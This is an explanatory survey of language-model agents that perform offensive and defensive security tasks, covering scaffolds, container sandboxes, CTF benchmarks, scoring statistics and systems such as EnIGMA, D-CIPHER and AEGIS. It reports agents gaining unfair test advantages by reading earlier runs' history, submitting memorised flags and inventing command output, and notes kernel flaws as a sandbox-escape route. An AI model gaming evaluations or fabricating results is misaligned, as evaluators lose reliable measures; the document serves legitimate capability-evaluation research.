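# Language-Model Agents That Use Shells and Graphical Interfaces for Offensive and Defensive Security Tasks

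## What a security agent is and how it is tested

A security agent is a language model that carries out computer-security tasks by operating a computer. The model writes text, a program runs part of that text as an instruction and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next. The task may be offensive, such as finding a flaw in a website and using it to reach protected data, or defensive, such as repairing the flaw or working out from log files what an intruder did. Offensive and defensive work require overlapping skills. For example, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and these testers work much as attackers do. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) calls security agents a dual-use technology, since an agent that finds a bug for a developer can find the same bug for an adversary.

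### The loop

The program around the model is called the scaffold. It first sends the model a prompt that states the task, the available tools, the rules and how to submit an answer. The model writes some reasoning and then names one action, such as a terminal command. The scaffold runs the command and captures the computer's output, called the observation. It adds the reasoning, action and observation to a growing record and sends the record back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The run ends when the model submits an answer or gives up, or when the run reaches a limit on steps, text or money.

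This design, in which one model alternates between reasoning, action and observation, is called a ReAct loop, after the paper *ReAct* (2022). Reasoning adds text to the record, but only actions interact with the computer and produce observations.

A beginner's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge illustrates the loop. In a CTF challenge, the solver must find a hidden string, the flag, as proof of success. *Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, includes a log of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, solving one of the easiest challenges, which was to find the flag in a given file without running the file. GPT-4 first listed the contents of its folder, which returned a single file name. It then confirmed that the machine had a standard utility for printing the readable text inside a file. Next it ran the utility on the file and kept only the lines with the opening characters shared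 by all flags in the contest. This returned one line, which GPT-4 submitted as its fourth action, and the environment confirmed the flag.

The run shows how the agent works but is not evidence of its skill, because the prompt already contained a solved demonstration of the same challenge. The prompt also included an instruction to reply only with commands, so the record contains no reasoning from GPT-4. A ReAct agent would have written a sentence or two of reasoning before each command.

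Another record in the same paper shows the loop going wrong. The challenge supplied a small program that asks for a password and then prints the flag. GPT-4 read the program at its second step and found the password in plain text, but never managed to enter it correctly. It submitted the password as the flag, learned that this was wrong, and repeated the same steps until it ran out of its ten turns.

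The record grows with every step, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Zhang and colleagues' scaffold shows the model only the initial prompt and its last three responses and observations. It also asks the model to write a log in every response, which can carry older findings forward. The scaffold in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole record until it becomes too long, then has the model summarise it. A long record can still cause problems when it fits in the context window. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested models of that year on ordinary programming tasks and found that they repeated earlier commands and overlooked recent results as the output piled up.

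### Terminal or screen

A shell agent works in a terminal. It receives text, either the output of its last command or an error message, and responds with another command or a short script. A single line can search a thousand log files.

A desktop agent works from screenshots. The scaffold sends one to the model, the model responds with a click, a scroll or some keystrokes, and the next screenshot shows the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that such an agent can use any program with a graphical interface, including old business software. But each action does little. To search those log files, the agent has to work through windows, or open a terminal, type the command and read as much of the output as fits on the screen.

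Text-only agents also have limits. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an environment without a browser, so they had to leave out many web challenges that require looking at a page. Some browser agents read the page's underlying structure as text instead of working from screenshots. According to Anthropic, this is faster but uses many more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

### What a container isolates

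The model usually runs on its maker's servers, but the risk is to the machine where its commands run. Some commands needed for a CTF challenge could irreversibly damage a real system. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing software, therefore runs an agent's shell commands in a sandbox, typically a container.

NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with application packaging. A container bundles a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of the file system, the running processes and the network, so an agent that deletes everything inside deletes only its own copy. All containers on a machine still share that machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel could let a program out of its container, and an agent with hacking skills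 might find such a flaw. A virtual machine imitates the hardware and runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. CyberDefenders' *Containerization* explains that this gives stronger isolation but takes gigabytes of space. UK AISI accordingly supplies containers for ordinary agent tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones.

A test often uses several containers. In Cybench, the agent works in a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The target server runs in a separate container, which the agent reaches over a private network. The agent may receive a copy of the server's source code, but that copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent has to get the real one from the server.

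Each run starts from a fresh copy of the test environment, so that an agent isn't affected by a server that an earlier run crashed or files that it left behind. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history of earlier runs. Even with a fresh copy, scores can vary with the computing resources available. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks.

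### The parts of a scaffold

The same model can behave quite differently in two scaffolds, because the scaffold controls what information the model receives and when. A test score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

The smallest scaffold has a single role, the executor, which explores the target, chooses an approach and carries it out. Bouchari and colleagues add an evaluator, which also uses a language model. It scores the executor's stated reason for each action before the action runs. If the score is low, the evaluator blocks the action and returns written advice. Because it judges each action in isolation, it may approve a series of sensible-looking steps that make no progress. To address this, a planner decides which kind of flaw to look for and how, with help from a component that first explores the target. The executor then follows the plan, and the evaluator judges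 actions against it.

Memory is whatever carries information from one step to the next, whether the full record, a summary or separate notes. One model can play all of these roles under different prompts. General-purpose coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code come with a scaffold that was not designed for security work. Claude Code can also start sub-agents, each with its own context window, and assign them parts of the task.

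### The tasks

CTF challenges dominate the tests because a program can mark them: the submitted string matches the flag or it does not. In the common "jeopardy" format every challenge stands alone. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, sort theirs into the six usual categories:

- Cryptography: recover an encrypted message, often by exploiting a weakness in the way someone used the cipher.
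- Forensics: find hidden or damaged information in files, memory images or recorded network traffic.
- Binary exploitation, or "pwn": make a compiled program misbehave, typically through an error in how it handles memory, and so gain access.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a compiled program does without its source code.
- Web: get at protected data through flaws in a website or the server behind it.
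- Miscellaneous: everything else, from data analysis to phone apps.

In an attack-defence contest, teams protect their own systems while attacking those of others, and a team can lose by neglecting either task. Patching tasks test only defence. The agent receives flawed software and must change it so that the attack no longer works but everything else still does. In an example from Anthropic, a login page accepts an empty password, and automatic tests check that the repaired page rejects one. Automated systems did a form of this work before language models. In 2016 they found and patched flaws in real time at the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA.

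In an investigation task, the agent gets logs or other traces left by an attack and must answer questions about what the intruder did. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. It can test whether an agent can chain many steps across machines, as a real intrusion may require, whereas a CTF challenge usually exercises one skill in a closed setting.

### Four sets of challenges

InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Yang and colleagues, who compiled the set, needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in 2023. Inspect Evals maintains a version, *InterCode*, without the 22 tasks that need internet access. In February 2026, its listed scores were 93.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 89.7% for GPT-5.1, so the tasks are now too easy to show much difference between strong models.

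NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, a student-run contest at New York University, so they are university level. The challenge writers used their own judgement to rate difficulty from 1 to 500 points.

Cybench holds 40 tasks from four professional-level contests held from 2022 to 2024. It rates each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times closely predicted the results of the 2024 models. Without hints, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

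The XBOW challenges are 104 web tasks commissioned by XBOW, a company that makes automated penetration-testing software. Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that outside testing firms wrote them from only a list of flaw types, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. XBOW made the tasks public in 2024, which weakened that guarantee. RedPick's *XBOW CTF Lab* counts 45 easy, 51 medium and 8 hard tasks. In *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, de Moor (2024) gives a human baseline from five professionals who had 40 hours each. The most experienced solved 85% of the tasks, the next in rank solved 59%, and all five together solved 87.5%.

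### Counting successes

The solve rate is the share of challenges that an agent solves. It is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because language models choose their words partly at random, and an early difference of a few words can lead an agent to take different actions. On an expense-claim task for desktop agents in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

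Let p be the chance that an agent solves a particular challenge in one run. The average of p over all challenges is the average success per run, which papers call pass@1. Success in at least one of k runs, or pass@k, counts a challenge as solved if any of the k runs finds the flag. When the runs are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

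1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 0.3 probability of solving a task on each run, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. This assumes that the runs are independent, which would not be true if a file left over from one run affected a later one.

The formula holds for a single challenge but can greatly overestimate success when applied to an average across challenges. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Using that average, the formula predicts that the agent would solve about 88% of the tasks at least once in five runs, but the actual figure was 52.9%. Tasks differ in difficulty, and extra runs add nothing on those the agent always or never solves. An agent that always solved half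 the tasks and never solved the rest would score 50% regardless of the number of runs.

Researchers don't know p exactly, so they estimate it from n runs, of which c succeeded. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting c/n into the formula gives values that are too low on average. To correct this, researchers calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs, drawn from the n, that contain no success, and subtract it from 1. If 3 of 10 runs succeeded, 21 of the 252 ways to pick five runs contain only failures, so the estimate is 91.7%, compared with 83% from using c/n.

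An attacker who can retry easily needs only one success, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is the natural measure of that danger. A defender who relies on an agent cares more about the chance that all k runs succeed. Papers write this as pass^k, and for a single challenge it equals p^k, where p is each run's chance of success. The agent that solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five runs solved only 15.5% of all the tasks in every run.

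Small differences between scores may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from single runs of the 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Security benchmarks have fewer tasks, and each task on Cybench is worth 2.5 percentage points. The two InterCode-CTF scores from February 2026 differ by three challenges, which is within their margin of error and too little to rank the models.

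Tests also differ in what they count as an attempt. Inspect Evals allows three wrong submissions within one run. In part of their tests, Zhang and colleagues made three separate runs and kept the best result, which raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 12.5% to 17.5%. The number of challenges counted can affect the score even more. 0sec (2026), the maker of a security agent, found that 39 of the 104 XBOW challenges no longer build from the original files. Its agent captured 45 flags, which is 43.3% of the full set and 69.2% of the challenges that still ran.

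## Shell agents with special tools and without them: EnIGMA and Palisade's plain agents

Abramovich and colleagues released EnIGMA, a scaffold for CTF challenges, in September 2024. It has special tools for operating programs that wait for typed input, such as debuggers, which a basic shell agent handles badly. Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that agents without such tools scored much higher than EnIGMA on InterCode-CTF. They concluded that interactive tools "are not necessary for strong performance". That conclusion is hard to extend to other challenges, because the two groups' tests differed in much more than the tools.

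### Programs that wait for input

A basic shell agent depends on commands that finish, because the scaffold returns the output only when a command ends. A debugger, however, stays open and waits for a new instruction after each one, so that the user can run another program step by step, pause it and inspect its memory. The scaffold sends no further input until the debugger exits, so both are stuck until a time limit stops the command and the agent loses the paused program.

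A connection to a challenge server causes the same problem. Suppose the server sends a new random number in each session and requires an answer calculated from it. If the agent has to close the connection before it can read the number, its answer will arrive in a new session with a different number.

In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) found a typical error in the logs of their own agent, which has no interactive tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, started an interactive reverse-engineering program and then sent that program's commands to the ordinary shell, which could not interpret them. A person at a keyboard would have typed the same commands in the same order. GPT-4 Turbo made similar errors.

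An agent can get around the problem by writing all of its input in advance, as a script. This works well when the commands can be chosen ahead of time. With a debugger, the next command often depends on the last output, so the agent may have to rerun the script from the beginning with one more line each time. The script itself can also fail. In one of Udeshi and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote a Python script to control a debugger, but the container lacked some of the software the script needed, and the agent could not fix the errors in several tries.

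EnIGMA instead breaks the interactive session into separate commands, which *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists. The debugger commands start the debugger on a given program, set a breakpoint (a place where the program should pause), let the program continue, move it forward by a few instructions, pass on any other debugger instruction, and end the session. A second group of commands opens a connection to a server, sends a line of text, and closes the connection. The debugger or connection stays open between turns, so the agent can read one answer and reason about it before sending the next instruction.

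EnIGMA also has tools that don't require interaction. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Other commands call a disassembler, which lists a compiled program's machine instructions, or a decompiler, which turns them into something closer to source code. A language model summarises long outputs. The prompt also contains demonstrations, which are worked solutions to challenges.

### What EnIGMA solved

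EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF but did much worse on harder sets. The table compares its solve rates with those of an older agent from New York University (NYU) that has no interactive tools. Udeshi and colleagues reran the NYU agent with newer releases of the same models. The HackTheBox set contains 50 challenges from a commercial training site, 30 in cryptography and 20 in reverse engineering.

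| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | HackTheBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 13.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Older NYU agent | 13.0% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | EnIGMA | 9.5% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | Older NYU agent | 6.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | EnIGMA | 7.0% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older NYU agent | 6.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

These scores come from 2024-era models and are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but the comparison still shows that a better scaffold helped unevenly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA solved only one more challenge than the older agent on NYU CTF Bench (27 versus 26) and fewer on HackTheBox.

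EnIGMA's tools may have helped more in some categories than in others. On NYU CTF Bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA solved seven binary exploitation challenges and the older agent solved three. A gain would be expected there, since these challenges often require an agent to watch a program's memory and then exchange messages with a live server. But EnIGMA solved two fewer reverse engineering challenges than the older agent, although a debugger should also help with those. With GPT-4o, EnIGMA solved seven more challenges overall, but only one more in binary exploitation. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion about any category.

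The older agent also had the advantage of newer model releases, so the table probably understates what EnIGMA's design added. The table also can't show how much of the gain came from interactive tools and how much from demonstrations, because EnIGMA had both, along with its file tools and summariser, and the older agent had a different design throughout.

Two runs that Udeshi and colleagues examined in detail show how much an agent's results depend on which tools it uses. EnIGMA with GPT-4o solved a cryptography challenge that their own agent failed. Their agent kept printing large files in full, which filled its context window. EnIGMA could read the files in pieces and edit a script, which it improved over several turns until it recovered the password. The tools that helped it were those for reading and editing files, not its interactive tools. In a reverse engineering challenge, EnIGMA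 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed even though it had a debugger and a decompiler, because it submitted plausible-looking flags instead of analysing the program closely.

Providing a tool therefore doesn't ensure that a model will use it. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *Cyber-Zero*, makes this point about EnIGMA's tools. Two openly available models were given the same interactive tools and solved 274 of 658 practice challenges. Binary exploitation was the second-largest category, with 163 challenges, but most of the solved challenges were in cryptography, reverse engineering and the miscellaneous category.

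The choice of model can matter more than the scaffold. *Cyber-Zero* tested a range of models in EnIGMA+, a revised version of EnIGMA. The original limited spending to $3 per challenge, which gave cheap models more turns than expensive ones, so EnIGMA+ allows every model 40 turns. On the 91 InterCode-CTF challenges that could be set up, with one attempt each, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 41.8% and a 32-billion-parameter version solved 65.9%. With the same scaffold, the larger model reached 82.4% after training on simulated records of CTF solving. Since those records imitated EnIGMA's format, part of this last gain may come from practice with the interface.

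### When the model invents the output

Abramovich and colleagues also described a failure they call soliloquising. The model writes a command, writes the command's output itself, and then reasons from that output as if the computer had returned it.

This is an easy mistake for a language model to make because it works by continuing a text, and the text it is given is a long record in which an output follows every command. A scaffold can prevent the simplest cases by cutting off the model's response after the first command. It can also require the model to put commands in a separate field, as many newer scaffolds do.

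Neither measure stops a model from inventing facts in its reasoning. In one of Udeshi and colleagues' runs, the agent only had to decrypt data in a local file, but it wrongly inferred that there was a server and tried to connect to it. Turtayev and colleagues saw an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, get stuck and submit flags from other challenges. This raises a further concern, because the model must have seen those flags somewhere, most likely in its training data.

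### Palisade's plain agents

Turtayev and colleagues started from InterCode's original agent and changed it step by step over several weeks. They removed 15 of the 100 challenges because 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website.

Their first design used many short attempts. In each attempt, the agent could take ten actions, saw only its last five commands and results, and received at most 500 characters of each result. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 challenges with one attempt at each, and 53 with ten attempts, each from a fresh start. GPT-4o solved 26 with one attempt and 43 with ten. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 49 with one attempt, and the group did not pay for more attempts.

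Next they improved the basic setup. The agent's input now included its whole history and up to 3,500 characters of each result. It ran on Kali Linux with extra security software, including packages that were missing when models tried to use them in earlier runs. They also used a feature of OpenAI's models that forced every response into a fixed format, so fewer commands failed because of formatting errors. The group did not let the agent use text editors or other interactive programs, to keep the design simple.

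The second main design was a ReAct loop with GPT-4o. Its first version had ten turns and solved 83% of the challenges. The third design, ReAct&Plan, had 30 turns. Before the twelfth turn, o1-preview read the history and wrote a plan for GPT-4o, which GPT-4o followed. With five attempts per challenge, this design solved 81 of the 85 challenges, or 95%.

| Design | Model | Turns | Attempts | Solved out of 85 |
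|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short loop | GPT-4 | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Short loop | GPT-4 | 10 | 10 | 53 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 30 | 5 | 78 |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, with plans by o1-preview | 30 | 5 | 81 |

The group also tried a more elaborate design, Tree of Thoughts, which generates five possible actions at each step, tries them all and continues from the two most promising results. It did no better than ReAct&Plan, and the group found further attempts with ReAct more useful.

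The paper compares the 95% with three earlier scores on the same benchmark: 40 of 100 for GPT-4 in the original InterCode paper, 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0 in Google DeepMind's test, and 72 of 100 for EnIGMA. Turtayev and colleagues used simple, well-known methods, and argue from this that the earlier studies underestimated the models. GPT-4o's improvement from 26 to 78 solved challenges, without planning or interactive tools, is good evidence for this. Developers testing whether a model is dangerous would have got a misleadingly low result from the short loop.

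### Does the result make special tools unnecessary?

Part of the gap between EnIGMA's 72% and Palisade's 95% exists because Palisade's score excludes 15 of the 100 challenges. If those 15 count as failures, Palisade's agent solved 81 of 100, nine more than EnIGMA. If they are excluded for EnIGMA too, its score rises to at most 85%.

EnIGMA also had one attempt at each challenge, while Palisade's best agent had five. In the short loop, GPT-4 solved 13 more challenges with ten attempts than with one, so a lead of nine or ten could come largely from retries. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) measured the effect of retries more systematically on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Raising the number of attempts from one to ten increased the success rate, as did raising the number of turns from 10 to 30, though each addition helped less than the one before.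 Extra turns often didn't help because the agent had begun to repeat the same command, whereas a new attempt gives it a chance to start differently.

The models also differed. EnIGMA had no reasoning model like o1-preview for planning. This seems to have mattered little, because when Turtayev and colleagues replaced o1-preview with GPT-4o for planning, their agent still solved 79 challenges.

It is unclear how much planning helped Palisade's agents. The score rose by 12 percentage points from the first ReAct agent to ReAct&Plan, but ReAct&Plan also got three times as many turns. When Palisade removed only the plan and kept 30 turns and five attempts, the agent solved 78 challenges instead of 81, a difference that could easily be chance.

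Palisade's other tests of this kind point to more ordinary causes. The agent solved 73 challenges without the fixed response format, and 71 when GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, replaced GPT-4o. Each of these changes lowered the score more than removing the plan, the extra software or the additional turns did. The response format is part of the interface between model and computer, so even Palisade's results give some support to EnIGMA's underlying idea that this interface affects the score, though they cast doubt on the need for a built-in debugger.

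A more serious problem is that the benchmark hardly tests the skills that EnIGMA's interactive tools were most likely to help with. Only one of Palisade's 85 challenges was in binary exploitation, compared with about a fifth of those in NYU CTF Bench. Twenty-nine were in "general skills", a beginners' category that includes basic use of the command line. An agent can do very well on this set without having to keep a program paused.

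Some of the answers may also have been in the training data. To check, the group told an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the group attributed to the challenges being easy. In another case, the agent used a web address from a different challenge and found that challenge's flag. The group could not confirm that the models had seen part of the benchmark, but thought it likely.

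He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, see this as a general weakness of the field. After reviewing 81 papers, they argue that pass-or-fail scores cannot distinguish real skill from a good fit to one benchmark, and that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do against real systems. Palisade's result is best read as a finding about InterCode-CTF, where a model with a plain shell, a reliable command format and a few retries did not need EnIGMA's tools. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to Palisade's best score on a similar selection of the challenges.

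### Taking away the decompiler

A cleaner test of whether a tool matters is to run the same agent on the same challenges with and without it. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues did this for decompilers in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (2026). They wanted to know whether software makers could still protect their programs by making them hard to decompile.

The researchers collected 24 reverse engineering challenges from contests held in 2025. In each, the solver must work out what input a program will accept. In December 2025 they gave the challenges to two general-purpose coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge and stopped at the first success. The researchers checked the logs and discarded any run in which an agent had found a published solution.

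Claude Code solved 15 challenges with a decompiler and 17 without one. Codex CLI solved 14 either way. On 20 of the 24 challenges, removing the decompiler changed neither agent's outcome.

A plausible reason, based on the logs, is that the agents could read machine instructions directly, whereas people use decompilers mainly because reading many instructions is tedious. The agents used a disassembler on every challenge, even when a decompiler was available. They used the decompiler mainly to get an overview and to find function names and text strings, and sometimes did not use it at all. On programs designed to resist analysis, the instructions also often contained details that decompiled code leaves out.

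In some cases the decompiler seems to have made agents perform worse. One program's decompiled code appeared to check the input with a function that never runs, and several agents analysed this decoy and got the wrong answer. Another program used error handling in an unusual way that the decompiled code obscured. Claude Code failed on it with the decompiler but succeeded without it. These failures are in a sense the opposite of soliloquising, since the agents trusted real output too much.

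The agents could also build tools they lacked. Eight of the programs each contained a small virtual machine with an invented instruction set that no standard decompiler can handle. At least one agent solved six of these by writing its own disassembler or a program to imitate the virtual machine.

Claude Code's two extra solves without a decompiler could easily be due to chance, because it had only three attempts per challenge. The programs were also small, and a decompiler's overview may help more with a large commercial program. Even without one, the agents had a debugger, emulators and software that can solve for the input a program requires, so the result shows that they could do without one specialised tool, but not how they would do with a bare shell.

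### Several terminals at once

An agent attacking a network may have to keep track of several terminals at once, which most CTF challenges do not require. One terminal might listen for a connection from a compromised machine, a second might hold a restricted session on that machine, and a third might be open on another host. A command that is harmless in one terminal may be useless or disruptive in another.

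Agents can lose track of the state of even a single machine. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which tested agents on Kali Linux, found that most could use the standard tools well enough, but the agents had trouble combining what they had learned over many steps and changing a plan that had failed. They also tended to act as if the machine reset after each command. Because they rarely saved intermediate results, they repeated work. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps.

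*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre built to design attacks for human defenders to practise against. Before building it, they tried existing agents on a training network of 46 machines and met a related problem on a larger scale. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got into the network in all three runs but never moved on to a second machine. Its connection to the compromised machine was unstable and failed eight times in total. Each time, the agent repeated the original attack and went back to exploring, whereas an experienced tester would first have set up a more stable connection.

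AEGIS therefore has its own terminal agent. An ordinary ReAct record scatters each terminal's output across many earlier messages, mixed with output from other terminals. AEGIS collects the output of all open terminals in one prompt and labels each terminal with its current state, including its machine and the session's privileges. A separate language model updates these labels. The agent runs simple checks whenever a session may have changed, so that this model has reliable information, and the system treats an unclear result as a failure.

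A second model checks whether a command has finished by looking for the prompt the shell prints when it is ready for more input. This prevents the agent from typing its next command while the last one is still running. Three more models keep a checklist of progress, shorten the agent's earlier reasoning to two sentences, and challenge its assumptions when it fails repeatedly.

Other parts of the design guard against the agent inventing information. The agent writes a placeholder for each network address, and the program fills in the right one from a map of the network. To prove that an attack worked, the agent must create a file in a particular place on the target. AEGIS then checks for that file through a separate administrative connection instead of relying on the agent's report.

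EnIGMA let the model hold interactive sessions with a debugger or a server. AEGIS also tracks where each session is taking place and whether it is the agent's turn. It planned and carried out an attack through several machines and took control of the server that manages the network's user accounts. None of the earlier agents had come close to this. However, AEGIS had administrator access to the whole network while it planned, and it tested each attack separately before combining them. Tung and colleagues report no comparison with and without the terminal design, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from that design.

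## D-CIPHER: one model plans and others act

A single agent keeps its overall strategy and the output of its latest command in the same record. According to He and colleagues, this record grew on long tasks until the model's reasoning got worse, which led to the move to teams of agents in 2024 and 2025. D-CIPHER, which Udeshi and colleagues released in February 2025, divides the record among several agents. One model plans, and others carry out the plan one task at a time. D-CIPHER solved more challenges than EnIGMA with the best model that both used, but it is less certain that the planner was the reason.

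### From a first look to the flag

D-CIPHER assigns each of its three roles to a language model running in its own ReAct loop. The agents share a container, so a file that one creates is still there for the next.

The auto-prompter goes first. It looks at the challenge files and any server, then writes a prompt that describes the challenge and suggests an approach. In one forensics challenge, the only file contained seemingly random numbers that were said to encode a QR code. The auto-prompter suggested studying the file's structure, turning the numbers into an image and decoding it. The auto-prompter often used up its turns without writing a prompt, so the scaffold fell back on a fixed template with general tips.

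The planner starts from this prompt. It can explore with shell commands, but it lacks the executor's tools for creating files and decompiling programs, because Udeshi and colleagues wanted to stop it from solving the challenge alone. When the planner delegates a task, it writes a description, and the scaffold pauses it and starts an executor with an empty history. When the executor finishes or gets stuck, it summarizes what it did and found. The scaffold then shuts it down and gives the summary to the planner, which revises its plan and delegates the next task to a new executor.

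In the QR code challenge, the planner first delegated two small tasks to examine the file. It used the summaries to work out that the remaining steps were to convert the file and read the flag, and then delegated those too. Only the planner can submit a flag or give up. All the agents share a budget of $3 per challenge.

| Role | Maximum turns | What its context holds | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
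| Auto-prompter | 5 | Challenge details and its own exploration | A starting prompt |
| Planner | 30 | The starting prompt, its own plans and commands, and every task and summary | A task description |
| Executor | 100 per task | Challenge details, its task, its own reasoning, and its last five actions and outputs | A summary |

An executor might take 40 turns and print thousands of lines while decoding a file, but the planner receives only the summary. The executor receives no information about earlier tasks except what the planner includes in the task description. Palisade's ReAct&Plan agent, by contrast, kept its full history after it received its plan.

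### Solve rates

Udeshi and colleagues used the same model in all three roles in their main tests. They also ran D-CIPHER without the auto-prompter and without the planner, mostly on NYU CTF Bench.

| Version | Model | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | HackTheBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 22.5% | 44.0% |
| Full system | GPT-4o | 10.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Full system | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.5% | not run | not run |
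| No auto-prompter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| No auto-prompter | GPT-4o | 9.5% | not run | not run |
| No planner | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0% | not run | not run |
| No planner | GPT-4o | 9.0% | not run | not run |

The paper's abstract gives D-CIPHER's scores as 22.0%, 22.5% and 44.0%, but no single version achieved all three. The 22.0% comes from the version without the auto-prompter, and the 22.5% comes from the full system.

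With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full system solved 38 of the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, compared with EnIGMA's 27. It solved 9 of 40 on Cybench, one more than EnIGMA, and 22 of 50 on HackTheBox, nine more. But D-CIPHER used newer releases of the models than EnIGMA did. The older NYU agent, rerun with newer releases too, solved 26, 6 and 19 challenges on the three benchmarks, only three fewer than D-CIPHER on HackTheBox. With GPT-4o, D-CIPHER solved 21 challenges on NYU CTF Bench to the older agent's 12, but only matched it on Cybench and HackTheBox. Udeshi and colleagues had chosen D-CIPHER's prompts and features using 55 extra challenges from an extension of NYU CTF Bench, which may partly explain its larger lead over the older agent there.

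### Removing the planner

In the test without a planner, a single executor received the auto-prompter's prompt and worked on the whole challenge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of solved challenges fell from 38 to 28. The loss was spread over five of the six categories, with at most three challenges lost in each.

The strength of this result depends on how many challenges changed outcome in each direction, which Udeshi and colleagues don't report. Suppose each change was equally likely to be a loss or a gain. If removing the planner lost ten challenges and gained none, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries. If it lost 20 and gained 10, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in ten tries. Udeshi and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so we don't know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Since Bjarnason and colleagues saw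 swings of up to 6 percentage points even with 500 tasks, a 5-point drop on 200 challenges is suggestive at best.

The result for GPT-4o is weaker still. Without the planner it solved 18 challenges instead of 21, though it solved one more in the miscellaneous category. Udeshi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When they reduced it from 1.0 to 0.95, GPT-4o again solved 18 challenges. They suggest that the higher temperature made the model more creative. Chance seems a likelier explanation for a drop after such a small change, and it could equally explain the drop without the planner.

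Even if the drop with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is real, planning may not fully explain it. The planner could start one executor after another, each with up to 100 turns, while the lone executor had 100 turns in total. The lone executor also appears to have kept the usual executor setting, which shows it only its last five actions and outputs. This suits a short task but is a handicap over a whole challenge. Some of the planner's benefit may therefore have come from the earlier results it retained. A single agent with a longer memory would have been a stronger baseline.

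The executor's ability mattered too, and good planning did not make up for a weaker executor. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku carried out the tasks, D-CIPHER solved 26 challenges, slightly fewer than Sonnet solved without a planner.

### What delegation costs

Each handover between executors can lose information. In the cryptography challenge that EnIGMA solved and D-CIPHER failed, D-CIPHER's first executors completed their tasks, but each new executor had to re-examine the files the previous one had left, and this eventually led to errors. The handovers worked on a reverse engineering challenge, where executors examined the program one after another by reading and running it, and the planner passed on their findings. The last executor used these findings to write a script that got the flag.

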